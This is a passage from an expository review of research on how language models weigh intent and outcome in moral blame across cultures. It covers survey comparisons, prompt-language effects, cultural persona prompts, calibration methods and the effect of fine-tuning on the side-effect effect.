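Models are also better at describing Western values than other people's. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere, with the largest errors in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. This fits the idea that the training text contains too little from those regions, but the estimates are predictions of people's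 values, not the models' own moral judgments.

### Like no one in particular

Any set of answers is closer to some countries' answers than to others', even if it isn't very close to any. Atari and colleagues report that GPT is near the WEIRD countries on the two main dimensions along which nations' answers vary, but is an outlier among all the nations on the third and fourth. Some researchers go further and argue that models have their own response patterns, which match no human population.

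In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 39 models. All the models tended to favour particular answer labels, such as "A". When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders of the options, the base models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of Americans, or of the people of any US state, than to an even split.

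Some groups still looked closer to the models than others did, which can happen simply because their members are more evenly divided. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, while 60% of one group say yes, 40% of a second and 90% of a third. The model is 10 points away from each of the first two groups, although their majorities disagree, and 40 points away from the third. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that how evenly a group's answers were spread predicted how close models were to it, regardless of the models' training.

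This is a serious problem for studies that compare distributions of answers, as Zhou, Qi and their colleagues did. It can't explain the results of Haslett and colleagues, who compared which items each respondent rated relatively high or low. A model that spread its answers evenly would have had a similarity of about zero to both Americans and Chinese people, but the average on the WVS questions was 0.43. The models in the 2023 study are also old, and a model can't sensibly answer many of its questions, such as whether the respondent has health insurance.

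*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that models' answers on any one topic are strongly biased and vary little, but that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. The results from Vicario and colleagues partly resemble this pattern, although the answers about sex and bioethics stay near WEIRD values across languages. If the bias is random across topics, a model's closeness to Americans on divorce doesn't help predict how it judges accidents.

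*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which examined models' moral reasoning in several languages, provides further evidence that models have a style of their own. Their judgments differed between languages, but their reasoning was similar, and utilitarian arguments dominated even where the cultures are very different. The Chinese answers showed no clear emphasis on collective interests or harmony.

Utilitarian reasoning about what to do usually concerns the consequences an agent can expect, so utilitarian answers don't establish that models give outcomes more weight than Westerners do. A utilitarian could excuse Grace for putting poison in her friend's coffee if she had every reason to think it was sugar.

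The two views can both be true. Across hundreds of questions, a model's answers can be closer to those of Western countries than to those of others, yet differ from every country's on many individual questions. For intent, the important question is whether the resemblance extends to judgments of blame.

### From values to accidents

If a model's answers resemble a society's on values, they can be expected to resemble them on intent only if people's values are related to the weight they give intent. There is some reason to expect such a relationship, since research links both to kinship. Curtin and colleagues trace a weaker concern with intent to intensive kinship, and Atari and colleagues cite research on kinship when they describe WEIRD people as individualistic and trusting of strangers. If kinship helped to shape both, a society's values would be a rough guide to how it treats accidents.

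But the guide fails in several known cases. Rural Ukrainians gave intent more weight than people in Los Angeles did, and Indo-Fijians gave it about as much weight as North Americans did. Urban Japanese gave it less weight than urban Americans did, even though Japan is rich and democratic and GPT-3.5 Instruct represented East Asian values relatively well.

The societies that gave intent the least weight are also missing from the surveys. Vicario and colleagues do not list Fiji or Namibia among the countries surveyed, and even if Fiji were included, its national average would be weak evidence of how people in a village on Yasawa judge.

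Even a strong link among people would not be enough. Suppose that researchers measured intent shares in the 49 nations and found that they, too, correlated at −0.70 with cultural distance from the United States. We could then ask whether GPT's answers were most similar to those of the nations that give intent the most weight. When two quantities have correlations $a$ and $b$ with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

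$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$ and $ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$

With $a = b = -0.70$, this gives $0.49 \pm 0.51$, a range of −0.02 to 1. So both correlations could be strong even if GPT resembles the nations that care most about intent no more than it resembles the others. A value near the middle of that range may be more likely, but the figures alone don't guarantee it.

The link would also have to carry over from people to models. It could do so through training text, because the people who write about divorce and religion also write about car crashes and negligence. But fine-tuning could break the link. Haslett and colleagues suggest that models resemble Americans on care partly because developers train them to be harmless. If so, models could resemble Americans on care without judging accidents as Americans do. Training a model to take harm very seriously might even make it less forgiving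 of accidental harm, although none of these studies tested that.

The questionnaires also mostly measure how bad people think a kind of act is, rather than how much intent affects their judgment. Many of the acts, such as cheating on taxes, are deliberate by definition. Two societies could condemn tax cheats equally and still disagree about someone who misread the form. In the data from Barrett and colleagues, too, how harshly a society judges an offence is separate from how much intent changes that judgment, and the WVS questions about justifiable actions measure only the harshness. McNamara and colleagues link the weight of intent to ideas about whether people can know each other's minds, which these questions don't cover.

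The vignette studies measure responses to intent and outcome, but they compare models mostly with Westerners, such as the Americans who rated scenarios for Schröder, Dillion and their colleagues. A finding that a model judges "like people" therefore usually means that it judges like Westerners, and doesn't show whether the model would match Yasawans or Indo-Fijians as well or better.

Models and people disagreed about bad luck and about what the kidney patients could have known. Neither disagreement shows whether the models' answers were closer to another society's judgments, again because people from other societies haven't judged the same stories.

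## Does the language of the prompt change the weighting?

People judge somewhat differently in a language they learned at school. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one man to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. One possible reason is that a foreign language shifts attention towards outcomes. In *Foreign Language Affects the Contribution of Intentions and Outcomes to Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2016) tested whether it also makes people give less weight to intentions.

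### Good deeds in a foreign language

In the first study, 107 native speakers of Italian or German read about actions with good results but doubtful motives, in their own language or in English. In one story, a couple adopts a disabled child, possibly to receive money from the state. Participants rated the moral goodness of these actions from 0 to 9, giving an average of 5.92 in their native language and 6.56 in English. Language made no detectable difference to ratings of two ordinary good deeds with no stated motive, such as helping a mother with a baby carriage.

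The second study reversed the conflict by having 144 Italian students read about kind actions that ended badly. In one, someone gives his jacket to a homeless man, and other people beat the homeless man because they think he stole it. The ratings averaged 7.46 in Italian and 6.87 in English on a scale from 0 to 10.

A general tendency to be kinder or harsher in English can't explain both results, because they go in opposite directions. But the two studies cover only the versions of the two-by-two design in which intent and outcome conflict, and they use different stories. The gap between those versions equals the intent effect minus the outcome effect, so the results suggest that intent carried less weight relative to outcome. They don't show whether people cared less about intent, more about outcome, or both.

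A later paper, *The Role of Intentions and Outcomes in the Foreign Language Effect* (2019), is a better test because it varied both intentions and outcomes. In a foreign language, intentions had less influence on how much damage people thought was done. Intentions and outcomes otherwise affected judgments of cause, wrongness, responsibility and punishment in mostly the same way as in a native language. The paper concludes that a different weighting probably doesn't explain why people judge differently in a foreign language.

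The original effect may also be small. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found the effect only when the agent has direct contact with the victim, and even then it was very small.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. People form many of their emotional memories in their native language, so a foreign one may stir less feeling. Reading a foreign language also takes effort, which could leave people less attention for considering the agent's intentions after they first react to the outcome. However, mental effort tends to make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, while a foreign language makes them more willing.

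In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found that using a foreign language weakened people's emotions even in the dilemma where it didn't change their judgments. They proposed that using a foreign language reduces access to social and moral norms. This fits their findings in *How foreign language shapes moral judgment* (2015), where people using a foreign language were more lenient about norm violations such as telling a white lie to get a reduced fare. This change in severity need not involve intent.

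### Why a model might shift for other reasons

Answering in English doesn't change an Italian student's upbringing. But a model that answers in Chinese may draw on different writers, because Chinese speakers wrote most of the Chinese text it learned from. Its judgments could therefore move towards those of Chinese speakers, which the foreign-language effect would not predict.

There is some evidence that the relevant training text changes with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* traced phrases in the answers of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, to matching web pages. About 97% of the pages matching its English answers were in English, and 89% of those matching its Chinese answers were in Chinese. But a shared phrase doesn't show that a page influenced the verdict. The most frequent matches for Chinese included essay-writing services and commentary on video games,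 which are poor evidence of how Chinese people judge accidents.

A model might also process some languages poorly, or process them through English. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, suggests that in languages the models processed poorly, their answers were either random or translations of the answers they would have given in English. If a model translates its English answers, it would keep its English weighting in every language, apart from translation errors. Newer models may work differently.

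### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so asking in Chinese tends to change both the language of the story and the language of the reasoning. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two by also testing mixed cases, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

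The study used 847 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and translated each set into the other language. Thirteen models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Nine of them completed all four combinations of languages. The other four completed only the matched combinations, two of them because they did not reason in Chinese when told to.

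The table shows averages of the nine models' results. The first column of figures gives the absolute change in how often a model blamed the narrator, and the second gives the share of its verdicts that flipped.

| What changed | Change in blame rate (percentage points) | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning language, Reddit posts | 7.2 | 18% |
| Story language, Reddit posts | 3.5 | 18% |
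| Reasoning language, Chinese dilemmas | 6.9 | 13% |
| Story language, Chinese dilemmas | 3.3 | 16% |

Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the blame rate about twice as much as changing the language of the story, but it didn't flip more verdicts. Flips caused by the story's language more often went in opposite directions and cancelled out. On the Reddit posts, about two-thirds of the verdicts that flipped with the reasoning language were more lenient in Chinese.

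The ratio of two to one also depends heavily on a few models. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with eight of the models, using Google Translate. Changing the language of reasoning shifted the blame rate of Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, by 28 points. The median shift across models was only about 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for changing the language of the story. Ernie and two other models also often failed to reason in English about a Chinese story when instructed to. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, the shifts were 5.2 points for the language of reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the story.

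Another problem is that the instruction told the model it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns an identity as well as a language. To separate the two, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. Fewer verdicts flipped, but the test had only 30 stories. Judging by the percentages, the improvement for Claude and Qwen appears to have come from a single story each.

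Some of the flips may have little to do with language, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling similar posts in English also changed many verdicts. A translation is also a retelling, so a fair test of the language's effect needs to compare the translation with an English paraphrase.

This study shows that verdicts change with language, but it didn't measure the effect of intent, because no post came in two versions with different intentions. An earlier paper by the same team, *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025), found that translation changed the verdicts of five models, but it didn't measure the effect of intent either. It also used 847 posts from the forum, apparently the same ones, so it isn't independent confirmation.

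The models' explanations hint that the prompt's language may affect how much weight intent gets. In one dilemma, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. In the English explanation, the administrator is to blame for stifling diverse views, while in the Chinese one the deletion is excused because the administrator "intended to maintain platform order". In another dilemma, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. In English she is to blame for the family conflict that follows, and in Chinese she is excused because she acted out of concern for the family. Both times, the Chinese answer cites a good motive and the English one a bad effect, the reverse of what a simple contrast between Western and Chinese judgment would predict. But the researchers picked these cases because the verdicts flipped between languages,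 so the cases may not be typical.

### More lenient, with the same weights

When both the story and the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, most models became more lenient. That could happen without any change in how they weigh intent against outcome. Suppose a model rates blame from 0 to 10 in three languages, with these invented averages:

| Version | Language A | Language B | Language C |
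|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental harm | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Attempted harm | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Intentional harm | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Intent effect** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Outcome effect** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Intent share** | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In language B, every rating is one point lower than in language A. The differences between versions don't change, so neither does the intent share. In language C, the average rating is also one point lower than in A, but the model now blames accidental harm more than attempted harm, so outcome outweighs intent. A study that reports only the average can't distinguish B from C.

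Yes-or-no verdicts are even harder to interpret. Suppose the verdict is "at fault" whenever the model's blame rating is 5 or more. In language A, every version except the harmless one gets that verdict, and the intent share of the verdicts is 0.5. In language B, the accident's rating drops to 4, so only the versions with harmful intent are judged "at fault". The intent share of the verdicts rises to 1, although the share calculated from the ratings stays the same. Researchers who base a cultural comparison on yes-or-no verdicts could therefore mistake general leniency for a much greater weight on intent.

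Li and colleagues found some evidence that the change in their models was more like the one from A to B. They estimated how much six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, influenced each model's verdicts. The ranking of these concerns stayed similar across languages (average rank correlation 0.88), while the models' general severity changed. Intent wasn't one of the six concerns, so a change like the one from A to C remains possible.

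### Six languages and nine

*One Model, Many Morals* tested thirteen open models on moral scenarios in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and scored how well their verdicts agreed with human ones, with 1 as perfect agreement. On the benchmarks translated from English, agreement was highest in English. But on a benchmark written and labelled in Chinese, it was highest in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

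In the most useful comparison, people in each language community supplied both the dilemmas and the judgments, so the scenarios did not need translating. Agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The low score in Hindi could come from models that can't do the task in Hindi, so it doesn't show that they impose English morality on Hindi speakers. If the two possible answers are about equally common, a model that always gives the same one would score about 0.33. In one of the translated scenarios, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because of overwork. The model rejected this explanation in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively, and gave no usable answer in Hindi, but accepted it in four of the other languages. The Arabic answer looks more like a misreading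 than a different view of excuses.

These scores measure agreement, not whether a model was harsher or more lenient in a given language. The study also didn't vary a character's intent while keeping the rest of the story fixed. A second model checked the explanations for 15 stages of reasoning, one of which was considering people's motives. But a model can mention motives often and still give them little weight, so this doesn't measure the size of the intent effect either. Aksoy's questionnaire in eight languages has the same limitation.

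*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* examines when the language of a prompt affects a model's judgments. Six models read stories in nine languages, including Danish, Japanese, Swahili, Hindi and Bengali, and rated the acceptability of the acts in them from 1 to 5. Fifteen stories concerned matters such as tax evasion and whistleblowing, where the right answer may depend on whether public institutions work. Each had an explicit version, which said that an institution had failed, and an ambiguous version, which left this open. Nine control stories were about private matters, such as deceiving a friend. The study measured how much each story's average rating varied across the nine languages.

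Ratings varied more between languages for the ambiguous stories than for the controls (p = .007). The explicit stories did not clearly differ from the controls. They also varied less than the ambiguous ones, but this difference, the study's main planned comparison, was not statistically significant (p = .086). The differences between languages were small. For the ambiguous stories, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34 points on the five-point scale.

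The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning has taught models to respond uniformly to obvious cues such as corruption, and that differences between languages appear only without those cues. A more mundane explanation is translation noise. The explicit and control stories had two translations per language, one literal and one more natural, while the ambiguous stories had only a literal one. If the analysis averaged the two translations, some of the noise would have cancelled out in every condition except the ambiguous one.

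The evidence that institutions are the cause is also weak. Across all nine languages, the correlation between differences in the ambiguous ratings and differences in the quality of institutions was only 0.16. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but the decision to exclude Chinese came after the data were collected.

None of these stories varied intent, so this study, too, shows a change in ratings but can't show whether the effect of intent changed. It does suggest a testable idea: if language matters most when a story leaves something open, language may matter more when readers have to guess whether a man meant to take someone's bag than when the story says he mistook it for his own.

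### Words for "on purpose" and "fault"

Even a study with all four versions in every language would have to translate them, and the translated words may not mean quite the same thing. Sperber raised this problem about the ten-society study, and it applies equally to models. German *Schuld* can mean fault, blame or guilt. The usual Chinese translation of "on purpose", *gùyì*, tends to suggest that the act was bad. A Chinese speaker might therefore deny that the chairman in Knobe's story helped the environment *gùyì* simply because the word doesn't suit good deeds, and that answer would look like a strong side-effect effect.

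Words for blame matter just as much. If a translation turned a question about wrongness into one about blame, the intent share could fall by almost 0.2 without any difference in moral outlook. It fell by that much between those two questions in Cushman's experiments. A word that is only harsher is less of a problem, because its effect would resemble the difference between languages A and B.

Li and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by keeping the question the same in all four conditions and translating only the stories. *One Model, Many Morals* used prompts written in each language, so its questions changed along with its stories.

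A common check is back-translation, which means translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. This catches obvious errors, but "fault" can become *Schuld* and return as "fault" even if German readers understood it as "guilt". *One Model, Many Morals* reports back-translation scores from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi, where 1 would mean that the original and returned words had the same meaning. These scores are for a list of moral words that the researchers used to analyse the models' explanations, so they don't validate the questions.

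Similarity scores for whole stories are too coarse to show whether a translation preserves intent. As with Schröder and colleagues' small edits, an accident can become deliberate while the rest of the story stays almost identical. Good translations can also score low. In Li and colleagues' example, "frenemy" was translated as a Chinese slang term that literally means "plastic sister", and the translation scored only 0.43.

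Their translations also adapted details to Chinese life, and some of the changes affect intent or blame. In English, the frenemy "would try so hard" to isolate the narrator. In Chinese, she isolates the narrator "on purpose", which makes explicit what the English only implied. In another post, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" in English "lies flat" at home in Chinese, slang that suggests she has given up on making an effort. Two bilingual reviewers checked a sample and found that the translations preserved the moral framing, but small changes like these could still change a close verdict.

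Researchers could check more directly whether the translation preserved the agent's intent by asking the model, in each language, whether the agent acted on purpose, as McNamara and colleagues asked their participants. They would also need to ask native speakers, because the question itself depends on each language's word for "on purpose".

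## Does asking a model to answer as someone from another culture change the weighting?

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, for example "Reply from the perspective of a Russian person". The model bases its answer partly on this text, so answers it associates with Russians become more likely without any retraining. A persona prompt is a more explicit cue to culture than the language a prompt is written in.

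A model's associations with Russians depend on its training text, some of which Russians wrote. Yasawans and Hadza have written far less text, and much of the text about them comes from anthropologists, journalists and travellers. Models can stereotype even people from large countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked models about their ideal job. Google's Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described a job running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Meta's Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

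### Naming a country

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested persona prompts on five older versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They used ten survey questions that place each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of diversity. Each model answered first as an average human being, then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The error is the distance on the map between the model's answers and those of the real population.

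For GPT-4o, naming the country cut the average distance by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. For GPT-3, the distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. The effect varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Without a persona, the model already answered almost exactly like Finns. Telling it to be Finnish moved its answers by at least 2.2 units, when 0.2 would have been enough. Switzerland and Luxembourg followed the same pattern.

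Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared naming a culture with only using its language. They asked ten models 63 questions, covering 11 countries and their main languages. For each question, they correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with those of real people. A high correlation means the models' answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. The table shows the average correlations for the two questionnaires they used, the World Values Survey (WVS) and one by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

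| Prompt | Hofstede | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answering as someone from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answering as someone from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the culture helped more than using its language, and worked best when the prompt was in English. This may be because the models learned about other cultures mostly from English text, which would often give an outsider's view.

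With most personas, the models' answers stayed close to their usual ones. When the models answered in English as Indians, their answers across 23 World Values Survey questions correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and at 0.20 with Indians'. Their answers as Arabs correlated at 0.57 with Indians' answers, higher than their answers as Indians did. Whichever country the prompt named, the answers were usually closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States or Japan.

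The personas also exaggerated some differences between countries and understated others. Real people in the 11 countries gave fairly similar answers about the importance of politics. The English-language personas varied more than twice as much on this question, and their differences tended to go in the opposite direction from the real ones. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, they varied only half as much as people did. A persona's intent effect could therefore be too large or too small, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy on other questions.

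### Simulated villagers

The largest known differences in the weight of intent involve small-scale societies. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja tried to simulate six of these, including the Hadza, who also took part in the ten-society study of intent. They call the simulated people "synthetic cultural agents" and built them in three steps:

1. A program ran a Google search for what characterizes the society and collected the text of the top results.
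2. GPT-4 used the most relevant passages to write a short profile covering matters such as kinship, values and the economy.
3. GPT-3.5 received the profile, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the society.

The search results for the Hadza included Wikipedia, National Geographic, a blog post calling their way of life "depression-proof," and a radio station's article about gut bacteria. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sources were written by people from WEIRD societies.

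The simulated villagers then played two economic games over a day's wage. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide the money and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. For each possible division, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the model answered yes or no 100 times. (A third experiment, on whether people overvalue things they already own, amounted to a demonstration with one simulated Aché.)

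In the ultimatum game, the simulated villagers rejected low offers far more often than real ones:

| Society | Low offers rejected in the field | Low offers rejected in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 43% | 77% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 10% | 54% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 4% (all offers) | 72% |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 0% | 68% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 0% | 73% |

A "low" offer is at most 20% of the money in the field data but 10% to 30% in the simulation, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable. The real Aché may also have had few low offers to reject, since they most often offered half. But these details can't explain gaps this large.

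González Bonorino and colleagues consider the results qualitatively similar to the field data, and the Hadza come first in both columns. However, the real Hadza led by more than 30 points, while the simulated Hadza led the simulated Aché by only 4, which could be due to chance. The Machiguenga came second in the field and last in the simulation. The researchers suggest that the high rejection rates might reflect growing contact with markets. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 rejected nearly every offer of half or less when given no profile, and the profiles only partly reduced this tendency.

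The simulated Hadza also behaved like a caricature. They accepted an equal split 83 times out of 100, but an offer of 60% of the money only 54 times. One explanation for turning down the larger share was that receiving more than the other player would violate the group's egalitarian values. Even an accurate description of a people's values can be a poor guide to what they do. Real Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing, but in the dictator game they most often gave away 10% or less.

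The simulated dictators are even harder to interpret because they refused almost every division. The simulated Yanomami, for whom there is no field data, agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposals. González Bonorino and colleagues describe this as close to pure self-interest, but a selfish player would agree to keep everything, and the simulated Yanomami did so only once in 100 tries.

### Personas that assign blame

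There may be no published study that gives models cultural personas and also varies what the person in the story intended. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) come fairly close because they measured blame. They selected 131 relationship disputes on which human judges disagreed, and created 500 personas by randomly combining age, gender, social class, political ideology, personality and one of six countries. Four models, answering as these personas, rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others).

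Chinese personas blamed the narrator most and French personas least, but ideology and personality mattered more than country. Authoritarian right-wing personas were the harshest towards the narrator, and left-wing libertarians the most lenient. One of the four models, Qwen3, did not follow the general pattern.

Older personas also blamed the narrator slightly more. Liu and colleagues connect this with research in which older people judged accidental harm more severely because they gave more weight to outcomes. But a persona that judged everything more harshly would produce the same result. Distinguishing the two explanations would require versions of each dispute with different intentions and outcomes.

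Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) studied gender in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They rewrote 11,270 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" in four versions each, changing the gender of the narrator and of the other person separately. A persona study could adapt this design by varying intent and outcome separately and giving each persona all four versions.

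In the same study, making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that a model blamed the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model, although the conflict stayed the same. Adapting the characters to the persona's country could also change the model's judgments, so it is safer to put the culture in the instructions and leave the story unchanged.

### What a Yasawa persona would have to get right

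The good-or-bad ratings that McNamara and colleagues collected in Fiji and North America show how a successful persona would judge. Suppose a model without a persona judges as the North Americans did. The first two rows of the table come from the field data, and the other two show hypothetical personas. The cautious persona closes a third of the gap between the two groups, about as much as GPT-4o improved on the map of values. The stereotyped persona is based on the stereotype that "these people ignore intent".

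| | Intent effect | Outcome effect | Intent share | Accidents compared with failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Americans | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 better |
| Yasawans | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.20 worse |
| Cautious persona | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.27 better |
| Stereotyped persona | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 worse |

A faithful persona should cut the intent effect by slightly more than half. The cautious persona barely changes it and still rates failed attempts as worse than accidents. The stereotyped persona correctly rates accidents as worse, but the gap is three times as large as it should be. Its intent effect is 0.45 too low, almost as large an error as the 0.52 with no persona, and its intent share is further off than with no persona. A researcher who checked only this order would judge the stereotyped persona the better imitation.

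A model could easily pick up this stereotype. Much of the text about moral judgment in Yasawa probably repeats the 2016 study's main finding that intent had no significant overall effect there, or mentions the norm against guessing at other people's minds. Neither implies that Yasawans are indifferent to intent. They accepted self-defence as an excuse, and they gave intent more weight after an exercise in which they listed thoughts instead of actions.

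These details would make a stricter test than the average ratings. A faithful persona's answers should excuse self-defence and give intent more weight after the same exercise. They should also show doubt that the accidents were accidents, as some Yasawans may have done. If the answers fully accept that a man took the wrong bag by mistake but still condemn him, the intent share might be right for the wrong reason.

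A model might pass all these tests only because it had read about the Fijian results. Researchers could rule this out with the method González Bonorino and colleagues propose for their own games, which is to simulate a society that nobody has studied in this way, then do the fieldwork and compare.

### Can calibration fix a caricature?

The main objection to persona prompts is that they produce caricatures, with too little variety when the question is repeated. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used the same map of values as Tao and colleagues and found distorted averages and too little variety in newer models. When Google's Gemma 4 31B answered as a typical human, its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country, but consistently not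 far enough. For each country the researchers plotted, the 2,000 simulated respondents also varied much less than real people.

Their first remedy is to have the model answer as individual people instead of as a country. They turn a real survey respondent's answers to ten core questions into sentences beginning with "You", then have the model answer other questions as that person. They average the results over many such respondents to get a prediction for the country.

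Abels and colleagues tried this method for ten countries and territories, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The method usually predicted average answers better than naming the country or describing people by age, gender and education. The gains were largest for places such as Ghana, which the models otherwise represented poorly. The sentences worked better when they were worded to guard against stereotypes, for instance by not implying that someone who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything else.

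The simulated answers still varied less than real ones, so the researchers added a calibration step. The obvious way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, but this tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Their method corrects for that. If the model gives rating $r_k$ a probability of $p_k$, the calibrated probability is

$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} \, e^{\beta r_k}$

A temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the answers out, and $\beta$ shifts them back so that the average stays the same. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.01, 0.81, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01. The average is 2.20 and the standard deviation is 0.51. Setting $T$ to 2 without $\beta$ raises the average to 2.50. With $\beta$, the probabilities become 0.11, 0.65, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.02, so the average stays at 2.20 while the standard deviation rises to 0.75. Abels and colleagues choose $T$ for each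 question by fitting it to human answers to the other questions, and the spread of the calibrated answers was much closer to that of people's answers.

Calibration is a good response to the complaint about variety, but it doesn't correct a distorted weighting of intent. The intent effect, the outcome effect and the intent share are all calculated from average ratings, which calibration deliberately leaves unchanged. If a Yasawa persona gives intent no weight, calibration will make the simulated Yasawans' ratings more varied, but the average weight they give intent will still be zero.

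Personas built from individuals are meant to correct the averages, and they require survey answers from the population in question. Abels and colleagues tested them only on the WVS, which doesn't vary intent. Researchers could build similar personas from the 151 Yasawans in McNamara and colleagues' study, using some of each person's judgments to predict the rest. But they would then already have the field data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

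Individual personas might help show how the weight given to intent varies within a population. The Yasawans' average intent effect of 0.45 could mean that everyone gives intent a modest weight, or that half of them give it none while the other half have an intent effect of 0.90, nearly as large as the North Americans' average. Calibration can't distinguish these possibilities because it adjusts the answers to each question separately, and they differ in how the same person judges two versions of a story. Personas based on real individuals could in principle reproduce those individual patterns, although Abels and colleagues caution that predicting a population's averages well doesn't mean predicting its members well.

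## Does fine-tuning or rebalancing the training data change the weighting?

A persona prompt affects only one conversation, while further training changes the model for every user. The most direct evidence on whether training changes how models treat intent comes from Raimondi and colleagues, who compared base and fine-tuned versions of three models. They used 80 stories like the one about Bill's gadget, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of how intentionally the agent caused the side effect, over 283 runs.

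| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Knobe first found the side-effect effect in people, who judge harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones. This gap was much wider in all three fine-tuned models than in their base versions, though the fine-tuned models also rated helpful side effects as more intentional. The tuned Llama and Mistral models rated harmful side effects about as people did, so their gaps were smaller than people's mostly because they attributed more intent to helpful ones.

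The same thing happened in models of other sizes. The gap rose from about zero to 1.70 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and to 3.08 in a Gemma model with 2 billion. In the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the human figure.

### Did the base models answer the question?

A base model that ignored the story and gave an arbitrary number would have a gap of about zero, whatever its training text had taught it about intentions. The base models' ratings look partly arbitrary, because they lie near the middle of the scale and their averages changed a lot from run to run. If a model picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 stories would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/40} = 0.50$ across runs. For the three base models in the table, the standard deviation was about 0.6.

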